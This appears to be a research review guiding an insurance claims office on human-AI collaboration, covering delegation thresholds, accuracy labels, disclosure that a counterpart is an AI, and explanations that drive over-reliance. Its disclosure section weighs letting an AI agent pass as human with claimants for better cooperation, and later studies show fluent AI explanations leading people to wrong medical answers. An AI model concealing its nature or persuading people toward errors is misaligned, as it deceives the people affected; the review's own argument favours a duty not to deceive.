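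For the same reason, the rise from 67% to over 80% does not mean that delegation made people better at recognising images. The evidence that delegation helped the team is stronger. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the images it passed on, so giving them to people raised overall accuracy from the AI's 75.8% to 80.0%. These figures imply that it passed on only about one image in six.

Telling people that the AI had chosen their images made no detectable difference to how well they did or how they felt about it. Each group had only about 65 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, these results give an office that wants to disclose the arrangement for accountability little reason to fear that disclosure will harm performance.

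### When to assist and when to automate

After assigning a case to a person, the office still has to decide whether to show her the AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients. The experiment independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The study measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

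The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

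Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both drew on the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow, and then sees that the AI puts the chance of disease at 60%, may count the prediction as separate evidence even though it is largely based on the same shadow. Because of these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related result from theory, in which who should decide depends on how much the person's and the AI's information overlaps and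 how much people ignore the overlap.

In an interview with MIT IDE, Moehring names two remedies: training people to combine probabilities, and training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. The second might produce an AI that is less accurate but a better partner.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn the choice between assisting and automating into a calculation. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. If the AI decides, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let V(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. Then:

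*automate if max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x); otherwise give the case to a person*

In an experiment to estimate V, 1,501 people each checked 30 factual statements. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they could search the web. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment was useful. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had just followed the AI. The best design therefore automates those cases and leaves the rest to people.

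| Design | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% |
| The same, but people do not see the probability | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |

The researchers later tested these predictions. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had committed them in advance to a second stage in which 2,000 people would each judge eight claims under every design tested. For the four designs in the table that involve people, and a fifth that showed only three levels of AI confidence, the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

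The value of showing people the AI's probability depends heavily on who assigns the cases. When people decide every case, seeing the probability raises their accuracy by about six points. Once the AI has taken the cases on which it is confident, the display adds only 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in the experiment. A designer who tested the display only in the first arrangement would conclude that it was essential. The simple threshold rule would also have worked well here, because unaided people were right 67% of the time and a threshold at that level gives the AI nearly the same cases as the full calculation.

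People in this study also had poor metaknowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues find that the fact-checkers followed the AI too little almost entirely because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Better evidence of the AI's reliability would not have corrected that overconfidence. The radiologists, by contrast, did give the AI's prediction too little weight. An office can't assume that its own staff resemble either group.

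Agarwal and colleagues also recalculated the best design for a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a leading model in mid-2026. The new design still sends a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than before, and it is only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### The case against letting the AI assign

A threshold works only if the AI's confidence is lower on the claims it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the AI in the claims office reports 95% confidence on the 100 unclear windscreen claims but is right on only 67 of them. It would keep them all, and the total number of correct decisions would fall from 953 to 935. The handler couldn't notice the problem, because she never sees the claims the AI keeps.

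Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement. A designer who has the AI's past scores and the correct answers can adjust the scores, and can adjust them again as the cases slowly change. There is some evidence that the rule also works after a sharper change. In a fourth experiment, Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People alone reached 48%. With a threshold of 50%, the AI and people together still reached about 63%, which suggests that the AI's confidence still separated the images it could label from those it could not. But the AI might be confident and wrong about a new kind of forged invoice that looks ordinary. To find out, the office would need to send the handler a random sample of the claims on which the AI is confident, perhaps 5%, or about 40 a month.

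Accountability is harder to fix by checking a sample. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control when an AI decides what to pass on. Someone also has to answer for hundreds of claims that no person has read. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues point to considerable legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation. The AI tools that the US regulator has approved for clinical decisions mostly support doctors instead of acting alone. Where a person must decide every case, the threshold can still determine which cases get more time or a second reader. A fixed division of cases makes accountability easier because a manager can write it down, explain it to a customer and take responsibility for it.

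A handler who receives only unclear claims also gets less practice with ordinary ones. If this makes her less accurate, a threshold based on her accuracy will fall, the AI will keep more claims, and she will practise even less. The delegation experiments were too short to detect this. Fügener and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and Hemmer and colleagues' lasted about ten minutes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an advice setting over a longer period, following nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or grown used to agreeing with it. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of whether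 the radiologists could still do as well without the AI.

People also say they want to stay involved in the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks at work and in private life. Respondents said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Only 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16.0% were "none". "None" rose to 31.8% for mental health and emotional support, while "the entire amount" rose to 25.3% for communication. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted AI agents less (3.02) than human workers (3.41) or teams of both (3.43), and their average desire for the AI to lead such a team was 2.65. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate somewhat less, although trust in the AI mattered far more.

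When respondents described in their own words how the AI should help, many wanted it to do most of the work and leave the final approval to them, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. Not all respondents wanted this. They asked the AI to carry out the task or take action in 48.0% of the descriptions, and explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary situations. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that an AI had chosen their work were just as satisfied as those who didn't, but they had been labelling pictures for ten minutes, so their answers are weak evidence of how a claims handler would feel after a year.

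An office could let its staff name the types of claim that the AI must never decide, and apply the threshold only to the others. In the example with four groups of claims, reserving all water damage for the handler would lower the number of correct decisions from 953 to 948 a month. The office can weigh that loss against what its staff and customers gain from having a person decide.

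## Choosing what to tell people before they delegate

If an office lets its handlers choose which claims to give the AI, it has to decide what to show them first. It could show the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy on each type of claim, or facts about the claims, such as the share of each type that turns out to be valid. Experiments suggest that information helps if it is relevant to a decision the person has to make, and that information about the AI may help little without information about the task.

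### Pairing facts about the AI with facts about the task

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of contextual information on 240 people in the United States. Each participant saw 12 short profiles giving a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. For each profile, participants could either decide for themselves whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or delegate the decision to an AI, whose answer they did not see.

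The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no further information. Another could open bar charts of the data, which showed, for example, what share of people with each level of education earned more than $50,000. A third could open charts of how often the AI was right about people with each level of education. The fourth could open both sets.

Participants made all 12 delegation decisions first, then classified all 12 people themselves, including those they had delegated. The researchers therefore knew for every case whether the participant alone would have been right. Each correct delegation decision and each correct classification earned five pence, which gave participants a reason to keep trying on cases they had already delegated.

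The table compares each group that had charts with the group that had none. Cognitive load is the mental effort participants said the task took.

| Charts available | Team accuracy | Cases delegated, of 12 | Cognitive load, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | +1.7 points | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| AI accuracy only | +2.5 points | +0.97 | +0.24 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 | +0.29 |

Only the 7.2-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0026). It amounts to just under one more correct answer per person. People with both sets of charts also did significantly better than people with either set alone.

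Most of the 7.2-point improvement in the group with both sets of charts must have come from better choices about which cases to keep and which to delegate. Delegating more could also have helped, since the AI was more accurate than the participants. But this group delegated only 0.68 more cases on average than the group with no charts, which was not a significant difference. Even if the AI had been 30 points more accurate than people on those extra cases, that would explain only 1.7 of the 7.2 points. The group that saw only the AI's accuracy delegated slightly more than the group with both sets of charts but gained much less.

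Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the AI charts help people judge how well the AI will do, while the data charts help them judge how well they will do themselves. Suppose the data charts show that 85% of people with a professional degree and 55% of people with an associate's degree earn more than $50,000, and that the AI is correct for 80% of the people in each category. A participant who always gives the more likely answer will be correct for 85% of the people with professional degrees and 55% of those with associate's degrees. If she sees only the AI charts, she has no reason to treat the two categories differently, because the AI is equally accurate in both. If she sees only the data charts, she knows which category is harder for her but not whether the AI would do any better. With both, she can judge the people with professional degrees herself and delegate those with associate's degrees.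 On 100 people from each category, that gives 165 correct answers, compared with 160 if the AI decides everything and 140 if she does.

A well-trained AI would seldom do worse than such a simple rule, so in practice the gain will depend more on what she knows that isn't in the charts. Still, the example shows how a fact about the task can partly substitute for metaknowledge, by giving her the odds that her own answer is right.

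Each set of charts on its own may have drawn attention to one partner and left participants guessing about the other. Their behaviour fits this account. Those with only the data charts rated themselves better suited to the cases than people without charts did, and they delegated least. Those with only the AI charts delegated most. These two groups differed significantly, by 1.8 cases out of 12, but neither differed significantly from the group without charts.

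These results don't show that either set is useless by itself. The published test statistics imply that team accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is roughly what chance produces when each person sees only 12 cases. With 60 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. If the AI charts alone really added 2.5 points, a study of this size would find a significant effect about one time in five, and it would need about 400 people per group to have a good chance of finding one. The results are consistent with an effect anywhere from a loss of two points to a gain of seven.

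For the same reason, the study does not establish that the two sets of charts reinforce each other. Their separate gains add up to 4.2 points, and the difference between that and the 7.2-point gain from showing both is well within the margin of error, so the combined effect may be just the sum of the two.

The usual argument against showing people more information is that it adds to their cognitive load. Here the group with both sets of charts reported significantly higher load than the group with none (p = 0.0006) but still did best. The AI charts seem to have caused most of the extra effort, perhaps because they showed how often the AI was right without showing why. But to prevent overload, the researchers had cut the profiles from ten attributes to four and made everyone spend at least ten seconds on each case. A handler with a queue of claims and a screen full of policy details has less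 attention to spare for charts.

The design may be less useful for experts, who were not among the participants. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that data charts may partly stand in for experience, and a handler who has settled water damage claims for ten years may already know what such charts would show. Even with both sets of charts, the human-AI team did not achieve synergy. The AI was more accurate than the participants, who would have done at least as well by delegating everything to it.

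### One accuracy figure for the case at hand

In a similar task, the result for facts about the AI alone looks more favourable. In *Beyond Predictions*, 272 people judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. This was an advice setting, so everyone except a comparison group saw the AI's answer before deciding. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

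| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in the case | 82.5% |

Only the 81.5% and the 82.5% differ significantly from the 78.0% that people achieved without AI, so the figures don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that any information about the AI's performance improved results. Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate raised the odds that they followed it by about 31%, but hardly improved their decisions.

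The accuracy figure for similar people added 2.5 points over seeing only the AI's answer, which is the right baseline for added information. The AI charts alone added the same amount in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, and the gain is again too small to distinguish from zero with about 55 people per group. The two studies' results therefore agree much more closely than their conclusions suggest.

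There are still reasons to expect the figure in *Beyond Predictions* to be easier to use. The researchers trained a second model to recognise where the AI tended to be wrong. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the current person's group. Participants saw one relevant number, whereas those in the delegation experiment had to open separate charts for education, occupation and so on, and combine them. Feedback after each case could also teach participants how often they were right themselves, which may have replaced some of the information in the data charts.

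A figure for similar cases can mislead, however, because the case at hand may be an exception. To test this, the researchers chose the eight cases the AI got wrong so that the figure was high for four and low for the other four. A low figure cut participants' odds of following a wrong answer by about 45%, and a high figure raised them by about 88%. When the AI was correct, the figure more than doubled the odds of following it. The gain therefore came mainly from less under-reliance, while the effect on over-reliance depended on how often the figure was misleading. A claims office would need to measure how often its own figure misleads before displaying it.

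### Labels that help people choose between AIs

An accuracy label can be much more useful when people can choose between several AIs. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 cases each, divided equally between images of possible skin cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For every case, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AIs. The good AIs were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

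Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good AI but also for a third of the bad ones, as might happen if a vendor advertises a flattering benchmark score. The table shows the accuracy of a randomly chosen AI, the accuracy of one with a high label, and how much the labels improved participants' overall results.

| Bad AIs out of ten | Any AI | An AI with a high label | Improvement with labels |
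|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 12 points |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 8 points |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 3 points (not significant) |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so with six bad AIs, the labels should have made delegating better than keeping the cases. But the labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, however many bad AIs there were. Participants delegated about 60% of cases when three AIs were bad and still delegated about 33% when nine were bad, although keeping the cases would then have been better even with labels. The labels helped because people who had decided to delegate used them to avoid bad AIs.

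Another 30 people faced nine bad AIs but saw a second label showing the quality of the data behind each AI. Together, the two labels were enough to identify the one good AI with certainty. This group got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their cases to an AI that was right 90% of the time, which lost them about five correct answers out of 30.

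The labels helped people decide which AI to use. To decide whether to use one at all, people also needed to know their own accuracy, which no label showed. They could have worked it out from the feedback after each case, but 30 cases across three tasks were too few to learn much from. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may also have played a part. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

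The labels had a large effect partly because choosing a good AI instead of a bad one raised the chance of a correct answer by 75 percentage points. Few offices will find such a gap between the products they are considering, or between the types of claim that one product handles, so labels will usually help them less.

People may need such figures because they are slow to learn them from experience. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at only about half the rate the evidence justified. They also carried their impressions from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy on one was no guide to its accuracy on another. People whose final estimate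 on one task was 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A handler who has spent the morning watching the AI settle windscreen claims correctly may therefore expect too much of it on water damage. The interface should show her the 70% figure when she opens the first water damage claim.

When an AI delegates work to people, different information about the AI can also improve different aspects of their work. In an early experiment reported in *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that information about how the AI functioned made people more accurate on the images it delegated to them, while information about the AI's advantages made them complete more images. An office that wanted accuracy but measured only the amount of work done would have chosen the wrong information to give.

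### Telling people that the other party is an AI

A handler who delegates a claim knows that she is dealing with an AI, but the garage that receives the agent's email and the claimant who is negotiating a settlement may not. Deciding whether to tell them is separate from deciding which performance figures to show, because it concerns people outside the office who did not choose to work with the AI.

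Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. The researchers told some players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told others the opposite. Players cooperated with bots in 46% of rounds and with people in 41%, because the bot's learning algorithm was better at keeping cooperation going. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage.

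This bias persisted as people kept playing, even when the bot cooperated. The researchers also told 190 other people that their partner was a bot but that players do better if they treat it like a human, and this made no difference.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with ChatGPT. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games that involved sharing money, trusting, cooperating or coordinating with a partner. The rest tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. In some pairs, ChatGPT made the decisions for one player, who still received the money. The researchers combined the decisions of people facing either ChatGPT or a human into an index of how much those decisions benefited the pair.

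| What people knew about their partner's decision | Welfare index |
|---|---|
| A human made it | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT made it, after chance assigned it the decision | 0.65 |
| Either a human or ChatGPT made it | 0.71 |

Across the treatments that disclosed the AI, players' decisions towards ChatGPT lowered the pair's expected earnings by 6%. Letting players personalise ChatGPT's decisions did not help. Players delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner would know and 42% when their partner would not. The study was later published in a journal as *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025).

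The uncertain players were not deceived, because they knew that their partner could delegate. Many expected it, but they did not know whether it had happened in their own game. This suggests that a general notice, such as "some of our messages come from an AI", may reduce cooperation less than a label on each message. However, the comparison is imperfect because players who knew about the AI made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, while uncertain players made only one. Making both decisions together may have encouraged players to treat the two partners differently.

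The effect also appears in conversation. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people took part in written exchanges designed to create closeness between strangers. The AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotionally engaging exchanges, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human.

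Results from a newer experiment are more favorable to disclosure. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. They told every student who played the AI that their partner was an AI. These students cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate with the AI and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With the same chance to chat before every round, students cooperated about 8 points less with another human than with the AI, a marginally significant difference.

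This experiment had no group that believed the AI was human, so it cannot rule out that disclosure reduced cooperation. It does show that people can cooperate with a partner they know is an AI at least as much as with each other. The conversation probably worked because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games and rarely defected first, so one agreement was enough.

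The reason people hold back may explain the contrast with the failed message in 2019. If they wrongly expect an AI to betray them, evidence of its good behaviour should help. But Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human and still cooperated less because they felt less guilt about exploiting it, which more facts about the AI would not change. Dvorak and colleagues found that players trusted in an AI's kindness less than in a human's, which is some sign that their expectations were more pessimistic and perhaps mistaken. Both low expectations and weaker guilt may play a part, and a chat might address either one by producing an agreement that people feel bound to keep.

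All these effects come from situations in which one party can gain at the other's expense. In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, where people labelled images that an AI had selected for them, telling them about the AI did no detectable harm. Disclosure will therefore probably matter more when an office's agent negotiates a repair bill than when it asks for a missing invoice. In negotiations, having the agent say at the start what it will do, and then do it, is a more promising remedy than hiding that it is an AI.

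### The duty not to deceive

Whether people have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI does not depend on whether knowing makes them cooperate less. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who measured how much disclosure reduced cooperation, argue that the people who interact with machines must decide whether to accept being deceived for better results, because deceiving them without their consent would violate their autonomy and dignity.

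Such consent is hard to obtain because a bot cannot ask a claimant for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where people accept not knowing who is playing because the result is better and fairer. But everyone at a blind audition knows the screen is there. A closer equivalent would be telling people that a message may come from either a person or an AI, which openly withholds a fact without asserting a false one.

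Some evidence suggests that people would tolerate more concealment than disclosure rules allow. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation (2.61 against 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 4). This only weakly supports a policy of concealment, because participants were judging delegation in a game played for small sums, and the rules had told them that delegation was possible.

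The games may also overstate the benefit of concealment in an insurance dispute. Players in the games both earn more when they cooperate, but a claimant who "cooperates" with an insurer's agent may be accepting an offer that is too low. What the insurer measures as efficient can conflict with her interests, and she is the one who lacks the information.

Commenting on the bot experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt hopes for a default right to know, at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A disputed claim clearly could. An office that accepts this duty can still use the experiments to choose the wording and timing of its notice, but a drop in cooperation would not be a reason to remove the notice.

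### A procedure for choosing items

The screen should include an item only if testing shows that it helps people delegate, or if the office owes them that information whatever the results. The following steps apply the evidence to the office with 800 windscreen claims and 200 water damage claims a month.

1. **Name the decision, the person who makes it and the moment she makes it.** "Help handlers understand the AI" is not a decision. "Keep this claim or delegate it, before reading the file" is one, and so is "choose which of two AI products to buy". The labels in the study by Erlei and colleagues improved the choice of an AI but left the decision to delegate unchanged, so an office that had not named the decision could easily have tested the wrong thing.

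2. **Ask what each item would have to show to change that decision.** If no plausible value would change it, leave the item out. The handler, who is right on 85% of all claims, already has a reason to keep water damage claims, on which the AI is right 70% of the time. Suppose the office can divide these further, into 100 burst pipes, on which the AI is right 90% of the time, and 100 slow leaks, on which it is right 50% of the time. She should now delegate the burst pipes, which raises the expected number of correct decisions on water damage from 170 to 175. Dividing windscreen claims into those where the AI is 94% accurate and those where it is 96% accurate would change nothing.

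3. **Turn the item into a rule if it settles the decision by itself.** If handlers have nothing to add on burst pipes, software can send those claims to the AI. Display the item only where a handler may know something that could outweigh it, for example that she has already dealt with the same leak in the flat upstairs.

4. **Put a fact about the task beside each fact about the AI.** The two should cover the same cases and use the same units, so that the handler can compare them without calculating. The right companion depends on the decision:

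| Decision | Fact about the AI | Fact about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delegate a familiar type of claim | Its accuracy on that type | Handlers' accuracy on that type |
| Keep or delegate an unfamiliar type of claim | Its accuracy on that type | The share of such claims that are valid |
| Choose between two AIs | Each one's accuracy by type | The number of claims of each type |

The better choice between two AIs can depend on an office's mix of claims, even if each AI's accuracy on each type of claim stays the same. Suppose one AI is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 70% of water damage claims, and a rival is right on 90% and 85%. If the AI is to decide every claim, an office with 800 windscreen claims and 200 water damage claims should prefer the first AI, which gets 900 right against the rival's 890. An office with 500 claims of each type should prefer the rival, which gets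 875 right against 825.

5. **Show the pair where the handler decides, and only when she needs it.** Erlei and colleagues recommend short notes next to the decision over separate documentation. An item that matters only for slow leaks need not appear on windscreen claims. Software might eventually learn when to show it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies such selective disclosure with limits that allow supporting information on only 30% or 70% of items.

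6. **Test the pair as a pair.** Had Spitzer and colleagues tried only one set of charts at a time, they would have found two small, non-significant effects and might have dropped both. The trial should also record how long handlers take, because a panel that adds five correct decisions a month may not be worth an extra ten seconds on every claim.

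## Deciding whether to show explanations and reasoning

Explanations and displayed reasoning usually accompany a recommendation, so they matter most in the advice setting. In many experiments, they have made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations, although designers hope they will help the handler accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. This can still raise the number of correct decisions if the AI is usually right, so a designer who looks only at average accuracy may not notice that people are also accepting more bad recommendations.

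### The early experiments

Before 2021, several studies had reported that explanations improved joint decisions. But in those studies the AI alone did better than either the person or the team, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) prevented this by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. It used three datasets, including the law-school admission questions described earlier. People helped by the AI did better than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

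*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting what price it would give, so they had understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it had badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

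*Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Vössing et al., 2022) describes two case studies of forecasting in the hospitality industry. People trusted the system more when it showed its reasoning and less when it showed where its uncertainty came from. Transparency also made their adjustments to the forecasts more accurate. Trust and accuracy therefore need not rise together, and a good design can include information that lowers trust.

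These mixed results are consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on average. Newer experiments help explain why, because their results are reported separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

### How explanations persuade

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 257 Chinese medical students tried to choose the best of five drugs for each of 15 patients. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Accuracy was the share of points on the correct drug. Half the students also saw an explanation of the recommendation. For a man with a previous heart attack and abnormal blood fats, for example, the explanation discussed his laboratory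 results and gave reasons for choosing a statin over the alternatives.

GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in those cases and lowered it by 4.9 points in the rest, for a net gain of 3.3 points.

In another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the researchers also separate the cases by whether the student's first choice was right:

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
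|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the first two rows, only one partner is right. The explanation moved students about 14 points towards the AI when the AI was right, and about 14 points away from the correct drug when the student was right, so it did not help them work out which of the two to believe. Accuracy still rose overall because the AI corrected students more often than it misled them.

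This kind of improvement is limited, because an explanation that only brings people closer to the AI cannot make them more accurate than the AI. Across all cases, people's accuracy rose from about 68% to about 71%, while the AI alone scored 73%.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the effect to the way language models write. A person who gives a hesitant or muddled explanation is often unsure. But a language model can produce equally fluent medical reasoning for a correct drug and an incorrect one, so a reader can't use fluency to tell them apart. In their model of how people update beliefs, a reader should weight a recommendation by the AI's accuracy, but she multiplies that weight by a factor that grows with the explanation's quality. If quality is the same on average for right and wrong answers, the factor inflates the weight she gives to both.

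The students' behaviour fits this account, although explanations caused only part of the excess trust. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations changed their beliefs as if it were 88% accurate, compared with 84% for students who saw none. Explanations also made students more certain of their final choices, including when the AI had led them to the wrong drug.

A larger study found the same pattern among people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 people 12 photographs of moles and asked them whether each one was a melanoma or harmless. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. One group saw only its prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows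 how much accuracy changed compared with working without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect in both cases. People were also more willing to follow written explanations than heat maps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model supported the error by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. The mismatch was visible in the image and is a real warning sign for melanoma,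 so a layperson had no obvious way to tell that the conclusion was wrong.

In some settings, explanations can reduce accuracy but not improve it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with showing no explanation.

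In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the psychological process by which explanations lead to over-reliance. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half the participants saw how much each feature, such as mileage, had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Participants never learned the right answers. On average, across the 12 cars, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to a right one about 0.6 times.

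People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People who held either attitude more strongly switched from right to wrong more often. Among people with similar attitudes, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people examine a recommendation but also makes them feel that they don't need to.

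This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, which participants reported after the task. Someone who had followed the AI a lot may have decided afterwards that it was competent. The correlation between explanations and harmful switches was weak (0.105) and, with 200 people, could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that trust and a sense of shared responsibility accompany over-reliance than that explanations cause it.

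### When the person knows something the AI does not

Persuasion is a bigger problem when the person has information that the AI lacks, because then she may be right to overrule it. Chen and colleagues designed their hiring experiment around this situation. They recruited 752 people to act as hiring managers and gave them 10 past decisions to learn from. Participants then judged 40 candidates, each with scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, the kind of impression a manager might form in an interview.

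A formula determined who should be hired, and it weighted personality fit more heavily than either of the other scores. The researchers told participants that the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have the personality score. They had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without that score but less accurate than people with it.

For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, but did not find out which ones were correct. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first saw only a spinning symbol and the words "AI is thinking", the second saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw three paragraphs. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.

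| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

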